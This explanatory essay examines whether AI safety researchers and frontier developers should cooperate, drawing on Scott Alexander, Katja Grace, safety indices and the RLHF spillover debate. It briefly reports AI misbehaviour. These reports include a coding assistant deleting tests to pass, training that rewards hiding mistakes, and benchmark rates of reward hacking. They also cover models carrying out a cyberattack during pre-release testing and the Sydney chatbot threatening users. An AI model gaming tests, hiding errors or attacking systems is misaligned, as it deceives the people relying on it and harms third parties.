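# Should AI developers and safety researchers be treated as allies? The case for cooperation in frontier AI development

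## Who are the two groups, and what would it mean to treat them as allies?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Safety researchers, who may work inside or outside these companies, try to find, measure or reduce serious harm from AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. These researchers depend on the developers for access to the newest models, for jobs, and often for any influence over how a model turns out. Many of them also think the developers are the source of the danger, so people in the field keep asking whether the two groups should treat each other as allies.

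Safety researchers come in roughly four kinds. Company staff test models before release, design safeguards and study why models misbehave. They see more than outsiders do, but their employer can overrule them. Independent evaluators work for outside organisations that test a developer's models, usually under an agreement with that developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed such agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Academics, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, are paid by universities, which makes criticism less risky for them but access harder to get. The fourth kind works on policy or campaigns. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, studies how governments and companies might manage the technology, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns and organised a 2023 open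 letter asking for a pause in training the largest models.

### Capabilities and alignment

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. In 2017, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2. The program improved as engineers gave it more computing power and more days of practice, until it beat top human players in one-on-one matches.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a user might ask a coding assistant to make a broken program pass its tests. The assistant could repair the program or delete the tests. Either would stop the tests from failing, but only the repair is what the user wanted. Alignment research tries to get the assistant to repair the program, even when nobody will check.

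The distinction is hard to maintain because a better-aligned model is often a better product. Customers don't want an assistant that deletes the tests, for example. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it listed closer use of human feedback among its safety aims. Training on human feedback (people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked) also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people pay for. Similarly, Goodfire's researchers working at OpenAI will analyse models during training for both debugging and alignment, and ITPro reported that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for this work.

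### The fossil fuel community

In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a comparison to show how odd this arrangement is. AI safety, he wrote, now works as if oil companies and environmentalists thought of themselves as one "fossil fuel community". In his version, Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

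He also supplied the reply he expected from people at DeepMind and OpenAI, that building AI and aligning it could go together like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. Which comparison fits depends on what one believes about the danger. A safety researcher who expects alignment to keep up with capabilities can be comfortable in the role of an aircraft safety engineer, who has no objection to flying. Greenpeace wants less oil because ordinary use of it does the damage. A researcher who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human), and that the best hope is delay, holds a similar view about AI while working for a company that builds it.

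The Thunberg joke is also partly true, since people worried about AI founded or helped found three of the leading companies.

DeepMind came first, in 2010. Its co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. TIME reported that he would watch how job applicants reacted when he brought up the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people at nearly all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn seriously about superintelligent AI, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Google bought the company in 2014.

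OpenAI's founders worried about both AI and Google, and the two worries are hard to separate. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, surfaced in Musk's later lawsuit against the company. A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Emails in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) show that in November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The public launch announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), was more optimistic, but it also warned that human-level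 AI could damage society as much as benefit it.

Worry about AI seems to have been part of the reason OpenAI was founded, but how large a part is less certain. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed the risks and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. But Musk was in court against OpenAI at the time, and the story served his interests. Alexander admitted he still hadn't figured out what the founders were thinking, since setting up a second lab probably started a race with the first.

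Anthropic is the clearest case. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, launched the company in 2021 with at least nine other OpenAI employees, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei explains the decision by arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of whoever builds the technology, so a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry if others copied it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

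The two groups also share funders. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first round. His biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* lists him as a former investor director of DeepMind and a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which study or campaign on catastrophic risk. Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook also invested in that round. He is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names as a key funder of AI safety organisations.

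People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the career of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a research post at Georgetown University, ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, one of the organisations whose independence Bak-Coleman questions. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's short public warning that AI could cause human extinction. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the academics most worried about what those companies are building.

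Because of these ties, a safety researcher who criticises a developer may well be criticising a former colleague, a friend, or a company in which their funder holds shares. The ties don't show that anyone is acting in bad faith.

### Three postures

"Ally" is a loose word, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind. There are at least three postures that a safety researcher can take towards a company:

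- Alliance: the researcher assumes that the company shares the goal of making AI safe, helps it on that basis, and keeps criticism mostly private.
- Conditional cooperation: the researcher helps on stated terms. Outsiders can check whether the company is keeping to them, and the researcher can withdraw the help if it isn't.
- Opposition: the researcher uses public pressure, through the press, campaigns, courts or legislation, to stop the company or constrain it.

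These terms describe conduct. A researcher can like a company's staff and still oppose the company, or distrust its chief executive and still cooperate with it under agreed conditions. The same researcher can also treat two companies differently.

The differences barely show until a researcher finds something in a company's data that the company would rather not see published. Suppose a developer shares training records for a model due for release in three weeks, and the researcher discovers that the training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes.

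An ally takes the finding to the company, argues for a fix, and lets the company decide what the public hears. The company may retrain the model, and the researcher will probably get to see the next one. But people outside can't tell whether the company fixed a problem or hid it, and if the company does nothing, the researcher can't do anything more while remaining an ally.

Under conditional cooperation, the two sides agree on what can be published before the researcher sees any data. Apollo Research's 2026 agreement with OpenAI is a real example, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals weaken its case. Apollo cannot publish what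 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Under these terms, the finding about hidden mistakes could be published, perhaps with some information missing, and readers would know roughly where the gaps were.

That arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and can therefore report. It can withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected. The second is that a company can withdraw too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the minimum conditions for independent evaluation drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve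 research organisations. He argues that they cannot deal with an evaluator who softens a finding in order to get invited back. His example is an invented family of rag dolls, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that any evaluator has acted on it. An evaluator that depends on keeping its access is in practice an ally, even if its cooperation is formally conditional.

An opponent would publish the finding at once and send it to journalists and legislators. The catch is that an opponent would probably never have had the records, because companies don't hand training data to people who are trying to stop them. Opposition runs on leaks, public documents and unhappy employees. (A researcher could also accept the data as a partner and then publish in breach of the agreement. That works once, and the next researcher who asks for records gets fewer of them.)

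In December 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued for more public pressure on AI companies in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Relying on a leaked text, he attacked a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic was quietly circulating and that, in his reading, would have made it extremely hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies are afraid of losing them. If he is right, opposition depends on the shared community too, because it is harder for an AI company to ignore people its own engineers respect than for an oil company to ignore Greenpeace.

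Alexander called the situation in 2022 an "alliance" and favoured keeping it, mainly because hostility would hurt the companies closest to the safety researchers. But he was choosing between alliance and something close to open war, and he hardly considered conditional cooperation.

### Two relations

A company's relationship with its rivals is separate from its relationship with a researcher, and the founding history shows how differently the two can turn out.

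The founders of these companies shared the worry that brought safety researchers and developers together, but they did not trust each other, and the worry kept producing new competitors. Altman wanted a lab that wasn't Google's. In a September 2017 exchange that Internal Tech Emails published, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the point of OpenAI was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with Musk that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and told Musk they were afraid that he might too. Musk resigned as co-chair the following February and started xAI in 2023. The Amodeis left OpenAI to set up Anthropic.

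So good relations between researchers and a company don't determine how the company will behave in a race. In June 2026 Hassabis, by then running Google DeepMind, said he was concerned about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In such a race, each developer cuts safety because it fears that its rivals will. A company in that position can pay its safety team well, give outsiders real access, let them publish what they like, and still release a model too early because a competitor is about to release its own.

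Companies could also cooperate closely with each other and still shut the researchers out. Alexander raised the idea of regulation that would let only three big companies research AGI and make them do it slowly and carefully. He thought this would satisfy the alignment community and delight the three companies. He may be right, but three companies that close could also agree to use weak tests or to keep the results from outsiders.

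The two relations can conflict. If rivals who distrust one another agree to slow down, each needs to know that the others are complying, and an inspector whom everyone regards as a friend of one company is little help with that. So a researcher who wants the companies to cooperate with each other may have good reason to keep some distance from all of them.

Amodei's plan for slowing the field makes the same distinction. In the first step, companies bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The second step, governing the pace of AI development, requires democratic governments and the rest of the industry to take part, and the third also requires China.

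## Would opposing AI companies hurt the most careful ones first?

Alexander's main reason for keeping the alliance in 2022 was that he expected safety researchers, if they copied the climate activists and tried to shame the companies doing capabilities research, to do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame. He took these to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their leaders might slow down, or their employees might grumble and quit. The companies just behind them, such as Facebook (now Meta) and Salesforce, would then take the lead, and he thought they cared less about safety.

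Later that year, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, replied to him and several others who thought trying to slow AI was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she tentatively guessed that some attempts would do good, though she didn't claim to know that any particular one would. She complained that people who feared extinction had dismissed the whole idea without much thought.

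### Who can feel shame?

Shame plausibly affects some AI companies more than others. A company that recruits people by telling them it takes extinction seriously will have staff who mind hearing that it doesn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. The point about hiring supports Alexander, since safety-minded engineers matter more to some companies than to others, but the point about regulators doesn't, because every large company has to deal with them, whatever its staff believe.

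A little evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which applies this kind of pressure on purpose. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure" to counter the profit motive, though the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had said the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, didn't return the institute's survey.

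xAI behaved as Alexander would have predicted of a company that can't feel shame. Meta didn't, although it was his main example of one. But Meta also faced legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, which may explain its fuller safety documents better than embarrassment does.

Grace answers that shaming is only one way to slow AI, and that many of the others don't single out careful companies. Her list includes restricting the supply of computing power, moving investment from large, poorly understood models to research on understanding them, and agreeing in advance which precautions each kind of result would trigger. One item would even favour a careful company, which could slow its rivals by publishing less research that helps them. Other items carry the risk Alexander described. For example, if campaigners persuade worried researchers to stop advancing AI, the companies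 that employ the most worried researchers will lose the most staff.

Alexander didn't oppose slowing AI either. He considered regulation backed by a coalition of labour unions, privacy advocates and anti-tech conservatives, as well as limits on training data and government-backed technical standards. His argument about shame was therefore against only one tactic. His concern about the others was that American rules don't apply in China. When he told AI policy people how hard an agreement with China sounded, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

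### How much delay would make up for a worse winner?

Alexander asked whether one would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He later added a third option, China in 2048.

Alexander said he had made the numbers up. They illustrate a tradeoff in which a less careful company wins, but the world gets four more years of alignment research first. Alexander thought OpenAI would probably be willing to try whatever half-baked alignment measures existed by 2040, even if they took extra time and money, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". But he also allowed that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060. Thirty extra years might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

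A small calculation makes the trade-off clearer. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are as invented as Alexander's.

Let R be the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, if the careful developer gets there first. At the same date the careless developer's chance would be G points higher, or R + G. Research lowers anyone's risk by r points a year. Opposition delays the outcome by D years but hands the lead to the careless developer. The risk after opposition is then

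R + G − (D × r)

which is lower than R only if D × r is greater than G.

If G is 10 points and r is 2 points per year, a four-year delay takes 8 points off the risk, but the worse developer adds 10. If the careful company's risk was 20%, opposition raises it to 22%. A six-year delay takes off 12 points, so the risk falls to 18%. Break-even is five years. On these numbers, Alexander's preference for OpenAI in 2040 over Facebook in 2044 is correct, because the four-year delay is one year too short.

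People on the two sides disagree about every input.

The lowest estimates of D come from people who think the followers are close behind. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In the illustration one year is worth 2 points, so opposition would be a clear mistake. Grace thinks regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. She notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also mostly left human cloning alone without any explicit agreement. These cases show that long delays happen, but not how often attempts at delay succeed, because she was collecting technologies that somebody had managed to slow.

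Grace counts more than alignment research in r. She points out that a year's delay gives eight billion people another year, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful. Public opinion can shift, as it did over a few weeks in February 2020, and so can relations between governments. But she also lists a serious objection, that safety research may work best on systems close to the dangerous ones. In that case, a year of delay now is worth less than a year of delay just before dangerous systems are built, and anyone with a limited ability to slow AI development should save it for then. She thought this could go either way.

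The formula also assumes that the careless developer would use the research as fully as the careful one. If it used only half, each year of delay would be worth 1 point instead of 2, and the break-even point would move from five years to ten. I think this is the best argument for Alexander's side, since a company that considers the danger imaginary has little reason to use safety research.

Grace also has a more basic doubt about G. If the usual argument for AI risk is right, she writes, a superintelligent system will pursue its own goals, and the feelings of the people who switch it on will hardly matter, though she adds that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room". Her argument suggests that G depends on how hard alignment is. If nobody has a method that works, careful and careless developers will both fail, and if alignment is easy, both will succeed. Carefulness matters most if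 a working method exists but takes so much time or money that only some companies would use it.

Finally, opposition might not give a careless developer the lead. If it slows every developer equally, G drops out of the sum and any useful delay is a gain. If there is an even chance that the careless developer takes the lead, the expected penalty is 5 points instead of 10, and two and a half years of useful delay would offset it.

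### Would the others keep racing?

Alexander assumed that the companies behind would carry on at full speed. Grace used some simple games to argue that this isn't obvious.

In her version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player gives up 1 unit to build, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

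She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. If they survive, the gains and losses are the same as in the original arms race. A player who builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, because building uses up 1 unit and the even chance of gaining or losing 10 averages out to zero. If neither builds, neither loses anything. If both build, each expects to lose 6, and a player who holds back while the other builds expects to lose 10. The best move is to copy the other player, so neither has a reason to start if both are holding back, or to stop alone if both are already racing.

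This helps Grace's case less than it might seem, because each player acts on the risk he believes in. As she says, if the chance of catastrophe is very low, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again. A chief executive who thinks warnings about extinction are irresponsible believes he is in that race, so he will build regardless of what the others do. Companies led by such people are the ones Alexander was worried about.

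She also built a spreadsheet model in which losing the race can be the better choice. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and an unaligned system has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the player moves all its effort to safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. With these settings, and a few others about how badly the rival might use its victory, the player should still put everything into safety, because a rival's win with half of that safety work is better than the player's own win with none.

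Grace says that the models "probably aren't very good" and that their results vary a lot with plausible changes to the inputs. Still, a company that falls behind can go on doing safety research, and the leader may use it. Alexander's argument leaves out this possibility, which the spreadsheet includes.

### What would safety researchers lose?

The rest of Alexander's case is that the alliance helps safety research. He wrote that the companies had treated safety researchers very well, funding their teams generously and giving them the latest models. He thought those teams did good work and weren't window-dressing. Declaring war on the companies might end that support.

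He was also thinking about recruits. Most AI researchers outside safety were students, academics or people on open-source projects, and they were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If safety researchers tried as hard as possible to prevent AI research, these people might start to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Lastly, the companies were willing to discuss stopgap measures. One team was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and they were listening. Demis Hassabis had sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down when it got close to superintelligence, and other friendly companies might join him.

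Alexander headed this part of his essay "Cooperate / Defect?", after the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can do better by cheating a partner who cooperates. He called the case for "betraying" the companies pretty slim. Grace objected to these terms. She argued that pushing for caution is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, since many of them agree that AI is a serious danger and presumably none of them wants to destroy the world. Asking for care also violates no one's rights, because no one has a moral right to endanger the world. She thought it would be more honest to describe the worry as "we might get punished". She also thought that talk of betrayal could itself do harm, just as someone who describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner will end up hurting their partner.

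I think Grace is right about the word, but most of Alexander's list still applies if we change it. A company that feels attacked can still cut off access, whether or not it has any right to feel betrayed.

It is unclear how likely that is, but the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, has kept some cooperation from the companies it criticizes. It grades them partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and it has never given any of them a high mark. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai all answered its 35-question survey in 2026. But answering a survey is a much smaller commitment than letting a critic study an unreleased model, and the companies may have answered partly to get better grades.

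The evidence on recruits is just as thin. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who feared that a push for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She counters with surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Researchers who believe that might welcome some caution, but they might still resent a campaign against their employer.

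Grace also objected to the word "we". Alexander was advising the alignment community, and people who talk about arms races are often advising the United States without noticing it. She pointed out that plenty of other people have a stake in the outcome. If a campaign would look like treachery coming from safety researchers, somebody else could run it. If only fear of China keeps the United States from passing laws to reduce the risk, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey, and the hundred or so who replied seemed much like the American researchers.

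This division of labour would protect the researchers inside companies only if the companies could tell them apart from the campaigners, which is hard when the two groups share funders, friends and former employers.

### How firm is the ranking of companies?

Alexander's argument depends on knowing which companies are careful. In 2022 he judged them by their founders, their culture and what their leaders said. Independent ratings now offer a way to check his judgment.

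For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing policies to tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts graded nine companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. Their scores can be compared with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

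| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | not scored |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | not scored |
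| Mistral | not scored | 0.33 | not scored |

Alexander's grouping has held up well on the institute's scores. The three companies he thought capable of shame are still the top three, in the same order in both editions, and score clearly above the rest. Anthropic also came first in the 2024 edition. The order of the other companies is much less stable, and Meta now ranks fourth.

Google DeepMind's position is different in the framework scores, where it came one point behind Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's document contained more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51%. Anthropic's score is further from that figure than from the median company's 18%.

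Neither rating measures carefulness directly. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and can't verify their claims, so xAI's rating may have fallen partly because it disclosed little. A framework only states what a company promises to do, and Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The two ratings overlap because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on frameworks. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, although reviewers set the grades, and the institute says it chose ones without conflicts of interest.

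Tests of the models themselves rank the companies in yet another order. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarised results on 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, so a company's care can evidently vary from one danger to another.

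A rating can also become outdated. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI said its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI had just received the second-highest score and the best reviews for risk assessment.

The grades most relevant for Alexander's purposes are those for "existential safety", meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute says the companies differ only marginally on the largest risks. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even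 as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the top four have also all weakened their pledges to pause.

Nobody can convert these grades into a value for G, because the gap between a D+ and an F doesn't measure a difference in the probability of catastrophe. But the grades suggest that G depends heavily on which companies the opposition slows.

If a campaign slowed only Anthropic, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI. Because OpenAI has the same grade for existential safety, the change of leader would do little harm (G would be small). But the campaign would also buy almost no time (D would be small), because OpenAI is hardly behind. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* put the two companies' newest models level on one index of capabilities and three points apart on another.

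A campaign that slowed only the three leaders would be more dangerous. The lead might then go to Meta, xAI, or a Chinese developer that American protesters can't embarrass, all of which have failing grades for existential safety. Alexander's warning applies best to this case and least to a rule that binds all nine companies, though a campaign against the three leaders could still help bring about such a rule.

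## Does safety research done with developers make AI safer, or only faster?

Alexander wanted to protect the safety research that AI companies pay for. That research is worth protecting only if it removes more danger than it adds, and some people in the field doubt that it does. They worry about capability spillover, which happens when research meant to make AI systems safe also makes them more capable.

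### When do building and safety go together?

The aeroplane comparison in Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* assumes that building and safety go together. For aeroplanes they plainly do. Passengers avoid planes that crash, so a manufacturer loses money when it gets safety wrong. Crashes are obvious, and investigators can find the fault and get it fixed in the rest of the fleet. No single crash ends aviation, so the industry can learn from each one.

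The claim holds for AI if customers notice the dangerous failures and want them fixed, if those failures show up in models too weak to do irreversible harm, and if the fixes arrive early enough to make up for any speed the research adds.

Some failures meet these conditions. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It would produce confident nonsense when asked about something it knew nothing about. A developer who only wants to sell accurate answers still has to fix that, and the work is at least related to stopping an AI system from deceiving people.

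*When is AI safety research harmful* points out that some safety methods may in turn require models to have new abilities. For instance, a model might need to understand human psychology very well to learn human values from examples, and that understanding would presumably also make it better at manipulating people.

The aeroplane comparison is weakest for failures that customers can't see. If a coding assistant writes a program that passes every test but contains a hidden flaw, the customer is satisfied until the flaw causes a problem. Commercial pressure therefore pushes developers to fix visible failures much more than hidden ones.

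### Training on human feedback

The case that people argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and usually train it on some good answers written by people.
2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people mark which ones they prefer.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score. If answers A and B score a and b, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance.
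4. The first model then practises. Training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

RLHF attracted safety researchers because nobody can write down a formula for "helpful and harmless", but people can often recognise it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he worked on the method at OpenAI because he thought it was the simplest plausible route to alignment. People, perhaps with AI help, would judge a model's actions, and training would favour the actions they rated highly. Before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, but he wanted it working so that researchers could move on to the harder problems. One idea he had in mind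 was debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with real human feedback rather than a synthetic substitute. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Some of the team later began putting the results into OpenAI's products.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF, in November 2022. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text predictor. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its release was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

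### How much time did it cost?

Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't that important commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He also argued that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

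He also thought that holding RLHF back would have let people go on underestimating what AI systems could do, and made progress more abrupt when they found out. The gap between what existing technology could do and what people have got out of it is called an overhang. He preferred gradual progress to a sudden rush at the end because he expected late safety research to be the most useful.

The argument over ChatGPT narrowed once the two men compared definitions. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic said 8–16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most investment was, and because the race between Google and Microsoft might bring in more. (These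 weeks are for the whole ChatGPT release, whereas Christiano's few days were for his own contribution.)

Both sets of numbers are guesses, but they show how large the disagreement is. In the earlier illustration, a year of research reduced the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. At that rate, losing 16 weeks of research raises the chance by about 0.6 points, and losing one week raises it by about 0.04. RLHF only had to improve safety modestly to make up for the lost time, though nobody knows whether it did.

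While Christiano and the critic were still arguing, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. The critic cited another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without RLHF. If that guess is right, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, and RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. That would count against Christiano's view that the two methods were nearly equal.

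### Does a small push grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, rejects his excuse that others would have done the same work anyway, arguing that obvious ideas in machine learning aren't always found immediately. For example, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for a few years before it became widely known and companies began training models to do it. The essay also argues that progress compounds, so a small speedup now can make dangerous AI arrive much sooner, and that these speedups add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own.

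A commenter objected to the essay's mathematics, and the objection is correct for the model the essay seems to use. Suppose capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, and doubles every year. A safety project that raises C by 5% makes every later level arrive about 26 days sooner, which is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The effect is the same whether the project finishes ten years or one year before dangerous systems arrive.

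A different model supports the essay. If AI systems help build their successors, capability (C) may grow faster than exponentially, for example as dC/dt = kC². A 5% gain in capability then removes nearly 5% of the time remaining before growth runs away. That is almost six months if ten years remain and about 17 days if one does. The 5% is invented, and a single safety project would rarely achieve it. So the more one expects AI to speed up AI research, the more damage early spillover does.

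The essay's argument about overhangs is stronger. Closing an overhang means finding out how to get more from existing models, which is capabilities research. Doing so would help if progress later slowed by the same amount, but nobody can promise that. The essay concludes that anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment should have overwhelming evidence for doing so, since money and prestige already favour it.

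That standard would also stop a lot of useful work. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default. The institute also avoided talking freely to other alignment researchers, partly for fear that its way of thinking would reach OpenAI and speed up capabilities. The essay quotes a later admission from inside the institute that it had been too cautious and should have shared more. More broadly, the essay argues that research on how to align a general intelligence will probably reveal something about how to build one, so a researcher who avoids all spillover will also avoid the most promising alignment work.

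The estimates may matter less than a concession from Christiano's side of the argument. RLHF was originally meant to lead to harder safety work, but a contributor who doubted that it depended on safety researchers admitted that follow-up methods, such as debate, hadn't worked well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected these methods to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. For several years, RLHF mostly led to better chatbots. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop it and worked on other things in the meantime.

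### Safety-washing

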